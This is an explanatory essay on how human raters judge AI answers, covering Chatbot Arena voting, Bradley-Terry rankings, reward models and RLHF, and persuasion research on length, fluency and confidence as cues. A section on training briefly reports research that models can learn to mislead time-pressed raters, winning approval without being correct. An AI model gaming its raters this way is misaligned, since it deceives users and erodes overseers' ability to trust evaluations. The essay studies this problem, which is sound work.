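# How people judge AI answers, and how fluency and length influence them

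## What are raters asked to judge, and what happens to their verdicts?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Much of what people ask them can't be checked against an answer key, so developers ask people to judge the answers. A rater is anyone who scores or compares AI outputs, whether a paid worker, an expert or a volunteer. Leaderboards use these ratings to rank models, and developers use them to train new models to write answers that raters would like.

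Both uses assume that a good rating goes with a good answer, but an answer can look good without being right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### The rating tasks

In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt (the text a user typed in) and picks the better one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, sees two models' answers side by side, and votes that the left is better, the right is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Its founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, explain in their paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they chose comparisons because they could not hold a large crowd of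 strangers to one grading scheme. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes.

In other tasks, raters give each answer a score. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs for pay) rate each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same answers for ten types of error, using a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether the answer was factually incorrect, repeated itself or went off topic. OpenAI combined the two formats for InstructGPT, a model from the same year as ChatGPT. About 40 contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as made-up facts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models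 to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The narrowest task is to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct, or ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was. The researchers compared these verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts treated as correct. For the passages, the gold labels came from several readers with no time limit, and for the programs, from a set of tests that a correct program has to pass. The comparison gives a false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. If raters approve 20 of 50 wrong answers, the rate is 40%.

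These formats don't all measure the same thing, and absolute verdicts can change over time while relative ones stay steady. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that didn't change during that period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. Voters may have come to expect more. They may also have read more closely and noticed more flaws. Chen and colleagues count both as pickiness, although only closer reading involves extra checking.

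### Two answers about leap years

Suppose someone asks how leap years work and gets two answers. The first is about fifty words long: "A year lasts about 365.24 days, so a 365-day calendar slips by roughly a day every four years. Adding 29 February every fourth year slightly overcorrects, so years ending in 00 get the extra day only if they are divisible by 400. The year 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not."

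The second answer is about 400 words long and has a title, bold headings and a bulleted list of rules. It covers the same material and adds Julius Caesar's calendar, Pope Gregory XIII's reform of 1582 and a paragraph on what happens to the seasons without leap days. All of it is true except one bullet, the rule that years ending in 00 are never leap years.

This contrast in form is common. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a single sentence of sleep advice, typical of an early model, with the kind of reply models give now, which has headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb.

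Length, headings and bold type are surface cues, features that a rater notices without checking the content. Assertiveness, or how confidently a text states its claims, true or not, is another. The long answer contains no hedges, and its false bullet is worded as firmly as the true ones. Assertiveness can vary independently of the subject. Hosking and colleagues changed it with a hidden instruction telling the model to write either as an authority or as someone unfamiliar with the topic.

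Fluency has two meanings here. A text is fluent if its grammar and spelling are sound. Processing fluency, a term from psychology, is the ease a reader feels in reading and understanding a text. A paragraph of tax law can be hard to read even if its grammar and spelling are flawless, while a friend's misspelled message can be easy. Both leap-year answers are fluent texts, but it is less obvious which has the higher processing fluency, since the long one's headings make it easier to take in and its length makes it more work.

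Scrutiny is effortful checking of whether an answer's claims and reasoning hold. How much of it would the false bullet take?

- Someone who remembers 29 February 2000 needs a few seconds.
- A rater who reads both answers attentively, which takes two or three minutes, can notice that they disagree about years ending in 00. That shows that one of them is wrong, but not which.
- A calendar for February 2000 settles the matter in perhaps thirty seconds.
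- A rater who has no idea where the error is, or whether there is one, has to check everything. At twenty or thirty seconds for each of a dozen claims, that is four to six minutes.

These times are guesses, but the last is close to a measured figure. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students compare pairs of Arena answers and fact-check them with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair on average. The lookup that exposes the error is quick, and most of the time goes into working out which line to look up.

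The rater may be right to pick the long answer. The person asking may have wanted the history, and a list of rules helps anyone who has to apply them. Longer answers are also often better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be good. If the longer answer is better in seven pairs out of ten, a rater who has only ten seconds and always picks the longer one will be right seven times out of ten.

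Length bias is therefore a preference for the longer answer beyond what its additional content justifies. It is harder to measure than a plain preference for length because it requires judging what the extra content was worth. One attempt is Arena's "style control", which estimates how models would rank if their answers matched in length and formatting. A rater who saw the false bullet but decided that the long answer's history outweighed it casts the same vote as one who may never have seen the bullet.

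### From a vote to a ranking and a reward

On Arena, a vote for the long answer becomes the result of a match between two models, much as in a sports league. The text itself drops out and only the winner and the loser remain. To turn many such results into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every competitor one score, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

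If model A has a score of 1.2 and model B has a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and A should win 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, of its matches against B. If their scores are equal, each should win 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference.

In practice, Arena starts with the votes and works backward to the set of scores that makes them most probable. If A and B were the only two models and A had won 69 votes out of 100, their scores would differ by 0.8. Each score comes with a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own, so models with similar scores can share a rank.

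A single vote barely affects a model's score, since each model had collected about 8,000 votes on average by early 2024. But if many voters regularly favour the longer answer, wordier models get higher scores, and the basic formula does not separate this effect from skill.

The same vote can also help to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer modified so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with scores for answers instead of models. Suppose the reward model currently gives the short leap-year answer 1.2 and the long one 0.4. The formula then gives a 31% chance that a rater prefers the long answer. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. This rater chose the long answer, so the loss is −ln(0.31), or about 1.17. If the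 two scores were swapped, it would be 0.37. Training reduces the loss by lowering the short answer's score and raising the long one's, even though the long answer contains a false bullet.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a model on a leaderboard is compared with others thousands of times, while an answer used to train a reward model is typically compared only once. With so little data on each answer, the reward model has to learn which features of a text tend to go with winning, and then apply them to answers that nobody has rated. Headings are presumably easier for it to detect than whether a claim about the year 2000 is true.

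Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Ouyang and colleagues established the usual procedure with InstructGPT. They first trained a language model on example answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for changing it too much. No human reads the answers in that last step, so the reward model's imperfect scores are the only judgment of their quality. When tested on contractors whose rankings were not in the training data, reward models predicted their choices about 70% of the time. Contractors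 agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

For mathematics and code, as Lambert describes, developers now supplement RLHF at this stage of training with a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from checking the result automatically. Ratings are still useful mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers usually keep only which answer the rater preferred and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. In some pipelines, a language model, rather than a person, ranks the answers.

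Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. One of their reward models learned from Arena votes, so a vote there can count towards both a leaderboard and training. Training acts directly on the reward model's score, so it might raise approval without raising correctness. This is the concern about models that learn to convince their raters.

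### What a rating is supposed to represent

Developers don't agree on what they are asking raters for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case and may overrule a rater who disagrees with them. Coyne classes InstructGPT as an example of this model. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they looked for contractors who agreed with the researchers' own labels.

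Under the evidence model, raters give the designers new information, either a fact or what a community thinks. Coyne's main example is a 2022 Anthropic project that let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

The authority model gives raters a say because they represent the public, whether or not their verdicts match some outside standard. In "jury learning", for example, the developer decides which groups of raters determine the outcome and in what proportions.

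This sorting is based on how research papers, several of them from 2022, described their own methods, and doesn't survey what the companies do today. Coyne also finds that real projects mix the roles. For example, Anthropic's team discussed hard cases with its crowdworkers in a chat channel, which made their judgments less independent than the team wanted.

What counts as a good rating of the leap-year answers depends on the role chosen for the raters. Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy, such as whether 2000 had a 29 February, but thinks the company may follow its own preferences on matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should answer a simple question with four headings. A single click combines both judgments. Coyne would separate them, with different instructions for each and, where needed, different raters.

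Which answer a rater should choose can depend on the instructions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when criteria conflicted in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who found the long leap-year answer more helpful, despite spotting the false bullet, could have been right to choose it for the training data but wrong to choose it in the final evaluation.

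How raters should be checked also depends on their role. If they are there to extend the designers' views, it makes sense to compare their verdicts with the designers' own labels. If they are there to represent the public, Coyne argues, it is inappropriate to make that comparison or to require raters to agree with one another. Questions of fact have a standard independent of both raters and designers, so a gold label from a calendar or a test can show that a rater was wrong whatever the developer had in mind.

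## When do people weigh the arguments in a message, and when do they go by cues?

Researchers can use a gold label to tell that a rater accepted a wrong answer, but not why. The rater may have checked the claims and misjudged them, or may have only looked at the headings. Psychologists who study persuasion faced much the same question decades before chatbots. They define persuasion as a change in someone's attitude after exposure to a message, and an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, thing or proposal, such as "that exam is a bad idea".

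By the 1970s, findings on persuasion had become hard to reconcile. Presenting a message as the work of an expert made it more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others and made it less persuasive in a few. Two models from around 1980 offered a similar explanation, that people sometimes think through the arguments in a message and sometimes go by something easier, such as who is speaking. If so, an expert's name should matter much more to someone who isn't following the arguments than to someone who is.

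### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine every message, so the amount of thought they give a message varies. They define elaboration as the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue. In their example, the US Treasury Secretary gives a speech in favour of a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out what he would owe under the new system. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or opposes it because he dislikes any tax increase.

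How carefully people weigh the arguments in a message depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated when the issue affects them or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Their ability depends on what they already know, how clear the message is and whether anything distracts them from it. Because careful weighing requires both motivation and ability, someone who wants to judge the arguments but doesn't understand them may have to rely on a cue such as the speaker's credentials.

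In a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock, distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so (described in Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999, *Persuasion by a Single Route*). Distraction seems to have left people less able to notice the flaws in the weak arguments and the merits of the strong ones. If it had simply made them more gullible, both kinds of argument should have become more persuasive.

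Petty and Cacioppo place elaboration on a continuum from no thought about the arguments to a full examination of each one. Near the high end, people change their minds because of what they think of the arguments, which is the central route to persuasion. Near the low end, they take the peripheral route and respond to a peripheral cue, something that can affect an attitude without any processing of the arguments. A cue may prompt a quick inference ("she's a professor, so she's probably right") or just attach a pleasant or unpleasant feeling to the proposal. The two routes are the ends of the continuum, and many cases fall between them.

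Elaboration is also different from mental effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each option to what he knows of the subject. The other hasn't, and reasons that "a" is seldom right or that "c" has come up twice already. The unprepared student may be thinking hard, but about how exams work rather than about the subject. Similarly, a rater who spends five minutes comparing the layout of two answers is still using the peripheral route.

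The model's main prediction is that as elaboration decreases, cues influence attitudes more relative to arguments. Another is that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and stand up better to opposing arguments.

Whether something is a cue or an argument depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker who worries about tar may weigh the reasons as arguments. A teenager who doesn't smoke may be vaguely impressed that there are twenty. For a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, the mountain scenery is a relevant argument.

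A single feature can thus play several roles. For the length of an AI answer, they might look like this:

- Length is a cue when a rater assumes that anyone who can write so much must know the subject.
- It is an argument when the user asked for a thorough explanation, because thoroughness is then part of what makes the answer good.
- It changes how much a rater thinks if a long answer looks too tiring to check, or serious enough to deserve a careful read.
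- It biases a rater's thinking if the effort that seems to have gone into the answer makes the rater read a vague sentence charitably.

These roles can have opposite effects. In a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues, summarised by Kruglanski and Thompson, people paid closer attention to arguments from a socially attractive source. The attractive source therefore increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. An impressive appearance can lead people to examine a message more closely, as well as to accept it without examination, so people could judge a well-formatted answer with a visible mistake more harshly than a plain one with the same mistake.

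### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980) made a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. In systematic processing, people try to understand and evaluate a message's arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts can usually be trusted" or "people generally agree with people they like". People can also apply such a rule to length, and Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, point out that those who do will find long messages more persuasive than short ones.

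Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route, which also covers feelings that become attached to a proposal without any rule. Chaiken's account puts more emphasis on the choice between heuristic and systematic processing. Rules of thumb save effort but are less reliable, so a person who uses them will sometimes accept a claim that a closer look would have ruled out. Chaiken expected people to process systematically when reliability matters more to them than saving effort, including when the consequences fall on someone else, as with a juror's verdict.

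Later versions of the model express this choice as two principles. The least-effort principle is that people prefer the easier way of judging if it is good enough. The sufficiency principle is that they keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be, a level called the sufficiency threshold.

Raising the confidence people want in a judgment, or lowering the confidence they have, can make them read more carefully. Suppose a rater wants to be 70% sure of picking the better answer, and seeing that one answer is longer makes her 75% sure it is better. She has no reason to read further. If a supervisor will review her choice, she may want to be 90% sure, and she would need to read more to get there. She would also need to read more if 70% were still enough for her but she noticed that the two answers contradict each other and her confidence dropped to 50%.

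In Maheswaran and Chaiken's study, people who believed that their task was important processed the message systematically in every condition. People who thought it unimportant did so only when part of the information went against the expectations set up by the rest. When the information was consistent, they relied mainly on heuristics. But wanting more confidence in their judgment isn't enough for people to process a message systematically, because doing so also takes knowledge and time. Heuristic processing needs little of either and can go on even in people who aren't trying to think about the topic (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015).

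The two models differ most clearly on what happens to cues when people do think. Petty and Cacioppo expect a trade-off. In the heuristic-systematic model, both kinds of processing can run at full strength together, and Kruglanski and Thompson describe three possible results:

- Additivity: the cue and the arguments each have their own effect. A rater likes the long leap-year answer for its look of authority, and likes it more for its account of Pope Gregory's reform.
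- Attenuation: the arguments contradict the cue and weaken its influence. The rater finds 29 February 2000 on a calendar, and the look of authority stops counting.
- Bias: the cue changes how the person interprets the arguments. The rater can't tell whether the rule about years ending in 00 is right, and gives such a professional-looking answer the benefit of the doubt.

On this view, thinking carefully doesn't generally protect people from being influenced by cues. Cues can even have more influence when the stakes are higher, because a person who cares about the result may look harder for anything that helps. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues in which people who dislike uncertainty gave more weight to a source's expertise when the issue affected them personally.

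### The classic experiments

Chaiken presented students at the University of Massachusetts with an interview in which an administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to a trimester system. He gave two arguments or six, and he either praised undergraduates or called them irresponsible and immature. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while the others expected to discuss a different topic.

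Increasing the number of arguments from two to six moved the students who expected to discuss the topic by about 1.7 points on a 15-point scale, and the others by about 0.8. The friendly administrator moved students more than the rude one did, by 0.6 points among those who expected a discussion and 1.4 among the rest. Only the 1.7-point and 1.4-point effects were statistically significant. The difference between the two groups of students was not significant for either arguments (p = .24) or likability (p = .25), so chance could easily account for it.

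A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave clearer evidence. It compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with one argument from a likable speaker. Students who wouldn't be affected by the proposal for years changed their views more in response to the likable speaker, by 4.7 points compared with 2.2 for the unlikable one. Those who might be affected soon changed their views slightly more in response to the five arguments, and this time the difference between the groups was significant.

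Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) raised a further problem in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. A person can notice that a message contains six arguments without considering any of them, so Chaiken's motivated students might have been counting the arguments rather than weighing them.

Petty and colleagues therefore kept the number of arguments fixed at eight and changed their quality. They played 145 University of Missouri students a tape proposing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong version used statistics and other data, for example that scores had stopped declining at universities that introduced such exams. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers told some students that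 a high-school class had prepared the report, and others that a commission chaired by a Princeton professor had. They also told some that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it might come in ten years, when it wouldn't.

Among students who might have to take the exam, average agreement was about 1.1 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones on the researchers' standardised scale, but only about 0.1 points higher with the expert source. Among the other students, strong arguments raised agreement by about 0.3 points and the expert source by about 0.7. The effects of argument strength and expertise both differed significantly between the groups, although the difference for expertise only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

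This is the central pattern the models predict, but the experiment shows less about how far expertise changes minds. Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who heard no tape. Only two groups were significantly more favourable than these students: those with something at stake who heard strong arguments from an expert source, and those with something at stake who heard them from a non-expert source. Among students with little at stake, expert and non-expert sources led to different attitudes, but neither source led to attitudes reliably different from those of the students who heard no tape. Part of the difference between the two sources may have come from students reacting against a proposal written by teenagers.

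The closest precedent for a rater facing a long answer is an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984, which varied the number of arguments (three or nine) and their quality. Students with little at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, as Wood and colleagues report, and quality made little difference to them. Students with a lot at stake responded to quality. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones, since each additional weak argument gave them something else to object to.

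These results suggest that inattentive raters will reward length whatever the added text says, while attentive raters will reward good additions and penalize bad ones. But an experiment on the number of arguments can't show how people respond to padding, because nine arguments contain more reasons than three, whereas an AI answer can get longer by repeating itself.

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, examined what happens when a message's content is hard to judge. Participants read a description of a telephone answering machine that was clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. It was attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine known for independent product tests, or to a brochure from Kmart, a discount store. When participants thought their task was unimportant, their attitudes depended only on the credibility of the source.

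When people thought the task was important, the effect of the source depended on the message's content. If the content was clear and contradicted the source's reputation, as when *Consumer Reports* praised a machine for poor reasons, only the content affected their judgment. If the content was clear and fitted the reputation, the content and the source each had a separate effect. If the content was ambiguous, both again had an effect, but the source worked partly by changing what people thought about the content, even though they were thinking carefully.

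*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) found a similar bias in some readers. The researchers made students happy or sad, then had them read a message from a credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source had more influence on the sad students' attitudes and coloured their thoughts about the message. So raters are probably most open to this kind of bias when an answer's quality is hard to determine, as it is for much of what people ask chatbots.

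### The predicted pattern

If the models are right, argument quality should affect people's judgments more, and cues should affect them less, as motivation and ability rise. The invented ratings below, out of 10, illustrate this pattern for AI answers. A "long" answer here is one with padding that adds nothing of value.

| Motivation and ability | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short | Effect of quality | Effect of length |
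|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High | 8.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The effect of quality is the average rating of the two strong answers minus the average rating of the two weak ones. The effect of length is the average rating of the two long answers minus the average rating of the two short ones. In the top row, the long weak answer is rated higher than the short strong one (6.5 versus 5.0), but in the bottom row it is rated lower (4.0 versus 7.5).

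A study needs all eight ratings to find this pattern. If the longer answers are also the better ones, researchers can't tell whether raters were responding to length or quality. Researchers also have to test whether length affects hurried raters differently from careful ones. A significant effect in hurried raters and no significant effect in careful ones doesn't establish that difference. In Chaiken's first experiment, this kind of comparison fell short of significance.

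Under the heuristic-systematic model, length can keep much of its influence even in the bottom row when content is ambiguous, because careful raters may interpret an unclear passage in the long answer's favour. But if length can act as a cue, an argument, a reason to think or a source of bias, a defender of either model can explain almost any result by choosing the role that fits. Petty has narrowed the options by linking the roles to the amount of elaboration. According to Kruglanski and Thompson's summary, he expects a feature to act as a simple cue when elaboration is low, to affect how much people think when it is moderate, and to serve as an argument when it is high. That makes his model testable, provided researchers establish how much people are elaborating before they look at the ratings.

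### Objections and replies

Critics have long objected that the definition of argument quality is circular. Petty and colleagues chose strong arguments from a pool that had produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, and weak ones from a pool that had produced mostly counterarguments. People who think about the strong arguments would therefore be expected to find them more convincing. The experiment doesn't show what makes an argument strong, and many later studies reused the same materials, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) notes.

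The usual reply is that the researchers used argument quality to measure how much people were thinking. If a pretest shows that thoughtful people respond differently to two messages, the size of that difference in another group indicates how much that group is thinking. The pretest did not guarantee that the difference would shrink when the exam was ten years away. This seems to me a sound defence of the interaction, but it doesn't settle what people respond to when they do think.

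In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken separated two things that the original materials had mixed: how desirable a policy's promised effects are, and how probable the arguments make them seem. Texts that promised more desirable effects were more persuasive. A "strong" argument may therefore not be a sound one, since a promised effect can be attractive without being likely.

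Kruglanski and Thompson make a more radical objection. In their "unimodel", there is only one route to persuasion, and cues and arguments are both evidence. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that we should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener reasons that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and that freon does so. Another reasons that experts are right, and that Dr Smith is an expert. Both conclude that freon should be banned by applying a general belief to a particular fact.

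Kruglanski and Thompson argue that the effect of a piece of evidence depends on how relevant it seems and how hard it is to process. Information about a source can be harder to process than an argument, as when the source information is a ten-page CV and the argument is a single plain sentence. They predict that if researchers matched cues and arguments for length, complexity and the order in which people meet them, motivation and ability should affect both in the same way. They present new data in support, but concede that "mountains of published empirical evidence" appear to contradict them.

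The elaboration likelihood model already allows for part of this. Petty and Cacioppo accept that peripheral reasoning can be complex, and that the same information can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. They distinguish central from peripheral reasoning by what a person is thinking about. The listener who trusts Dr Smith might reason at length about his career and motives and still never consider what freon does. Kruglanski and Thompson would agree that the listener hasn't considered freon's effects, but they deny that this makes the listener's reasoning a different kind of process.

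For ratings of AI answers, the disagreement matters mainly when an error is easy to see. If an answer gives 7 × 8 as 54, even a hurried rater may catch the mistake, although it is in the content. According to the unimodel, this is because the evidence is simple and takes little motivation or ability to use. A strict division between cues and content would suggest that hurried raters miss errors of every kind, but the continuum in the elaboration likelihood model also allows them to catch easy ones. Both sides can therefore agree that a study should record how hard each error is to find.

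The replication dispute concerns need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that people who enjoy thinking distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments than people who don't. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the test in *Many Labs 3*, a project that ran the same set of experiments at some twenty universities and online. They used a far larger sample than the original study and did not find this difference.

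Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) replied that the replication had departed from the original method and ignored conditions that later research had shown to matter. When they ran both versions, the interaction appeared under the procedure they considered optimal but not under one modelled on *Many Labs 3*. Their reply is stronger for testing this explanation instead of only pointing to differences after a failure. But Petty helped create the model, and an effect that depends on such details of procedure may not carry over to a rating website. The dispute also concerns only one source of motivation, a personality trait, and does not affect the experiments on personal relevance and distraction.

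### When the message is an answer to be rated

The classic experiments measured whether a message changed people's attitudes. Someone rating a text usually has no earlier attitude to change and has been told to judge the text, which could itself encourage scrutiny. In the 1981 experiment, Petty and colleagues also asked students directly how good the arguments were. On an 11-point scale, those who heard the strong arguments rated them 8.9 on average, and those who heard the weak ones rated them 4.5. The researchers mention no difference in these ratings between students with much and little at stake, although the two groups had responded very differently when asked about the exam itself. People may notice that an argument is poor without letting it affect their opinion, and raters are asked to report what they noticed.

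What the task asks people to notice matters, though. The same students thought they were helping to rate the tapes for broadcast on a campus radio station, and their ratings of the speaker's voice were almost unrelated to whether they agreed with him. A rater told to pick the "better" answer can judge the content, the delivery or both.

Raters also differ in their stake in the result. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may have typed a question because they want to know the answer. Paid contractors often judge answers to other people's questions and will never act on them, so they are more like the students whose exam was ten years away. But neither group has much reason to want a particular model to win. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a couple who want the best mortgage and don't mind which bank provides it. They expect relatively objective thinking in such cases, if the couple knows enough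 to compare the offers.

Arena voters don't see the models' names, so they have to infer competence from the text instead of relying on a known reputation. Students in the 1981 experiment made this kind of inference, rating the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Telling them that he represented a Princeton professor's commission or a high-school class made less difference (6.8 and 5.7). *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* builds on this result, proposing that people sometimes evaluate a few arguments, conclude that the source is an expert, and then trust the source on everything else. A rater who recognises three correct facts about leap years might likewise trust the bullet she can't verify. People could also infer expertise from how easy an answer is to read.

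These experiments used single messages. When a rater compares two answers instead, a disagreement between them can lower her confidence and so make her read more closely. The comparison won't alert her to an error that both answers share.

How long an opinion lasts hardly matters for votes on AI answers, though persuasion researchers cared about it. In Chaiken's first experiment, the likable speaker's influence on students with no discussion ahead of them fell from 2.6 points to 1.7 in about ten days. A vote counts immediately and stays in the data even if the rater would choose differently a week later.

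The largest difference is that the persuasion experiments measured whether people responded to arguments that seemed strong on reflection, whether or not they were true. Petty and Cacioppo say that researchers may make up information to construct such arguments. A student who was impressed by invented statistics counted as having taken the central route. People can therefore elaborate on a message without checking whether its claims are true. A rater who thinks about the false rule that years ending in 00 are never leap years may correctly remember that 1900 wasn't one and become more confident in the rule.

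## Why would fluent, long or confident text seem better?

A cue can influence a rater only if she connects it with quality, knowingly or not. People have had good reasons to make that connection when the writer was human, and the reasons differ for ease of reading, length and confidence.

### Ease of reading

Psychologists usually explain the appeal of fluent text by saying that readers take the ease of reading a sentence as evidence that it is true, without asking why it was easy. This often works, because a claim that fits what someone already knows is easier to process. But a claim can also be easy to process for many reasons that have no bearing on whether it is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists strong contrast between print and background, readable handwriting, clear fonts, clear audio and a familiar accent.

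In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Blue and red statements were easy to see, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. Students judged the statements that were easier to see true more often.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) put the effect at 0.13 standard deviations, which is small. With a difference of that size, a random rating from the higher set is higher than a random rating from the lower set about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

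Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then judge a second list that mixes those statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, or about 60% on the same scale. That estimate is corrected for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones.

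Ease may not be the whole explanation. A rival theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and that people judge well-connected statements to be true. The colour experiment avoids this problem because colour adds nothing to memory, but it found a much smaller effect.

Ye and colleagues found that repeating the gist of a claim in other words increased belief in it at least as much as repeating it exactly, although only 16 of their 366 estimates came from studies of gist repetition. A chatbot's answer often makes a claim in its opening, again in a bullet and again in its summary, so a rater may find the claim more believable by the end. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments repeated separate statements, not points within one text.

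Second, the effect of repetition depends on what people were doing when they first met a statement. If they only read it, or rated something irrelevant such as how interesting it was, repetition later raised its perceived truth by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If they had judged its truth the first time, the effect was 0.10 and not reliably different from zero. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, also found no effect when people concentrated on accuracy. Warning people that some statements might be false made no detectable difference in Ye and colleagues' data.

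This suggests that raters are less influenced by how an answer is presented when they are asked "is this correct?" than when they are asked which answer they like. But the question can't remove that influence completely, because the students in Reber and Schwarz's study were judging truth from the start and the colour of the text still influenced them.

Ease may also matter more when a reader has something to compare it with, as a rater always does with two answers side by side. Wänke and Hansen (2015) discuss this question in *Relative Processing Fluency*. In Ye and colleagues' data, the repetition effect was 0.38 when the same people judged repeated and new statements, and 0.17 when separate groups judged each kind. But only five estimates came from separate groups, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

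### Does it help to know better?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made claims more believable even when people had the knowledge to reject them. They tested statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Researchers had long assumed that repetition could sway people only on matters they knew nothing about.

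They then compared two accounts of how people reach a verdict. In the knowledge-first account, a reader searches memory, and ease matters only if the search fails. In the ease-first account, a reader who finds the statement easy calls it true straight away, and searches memory only if it doesn't feel easy. Let K be the chance that a search finds the relevant fact, F the chance that ease settles the matter when it has the opportunity, and G the chance of guessing "true". The chance of wrongly accepting a false statement is then

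- knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)
- ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

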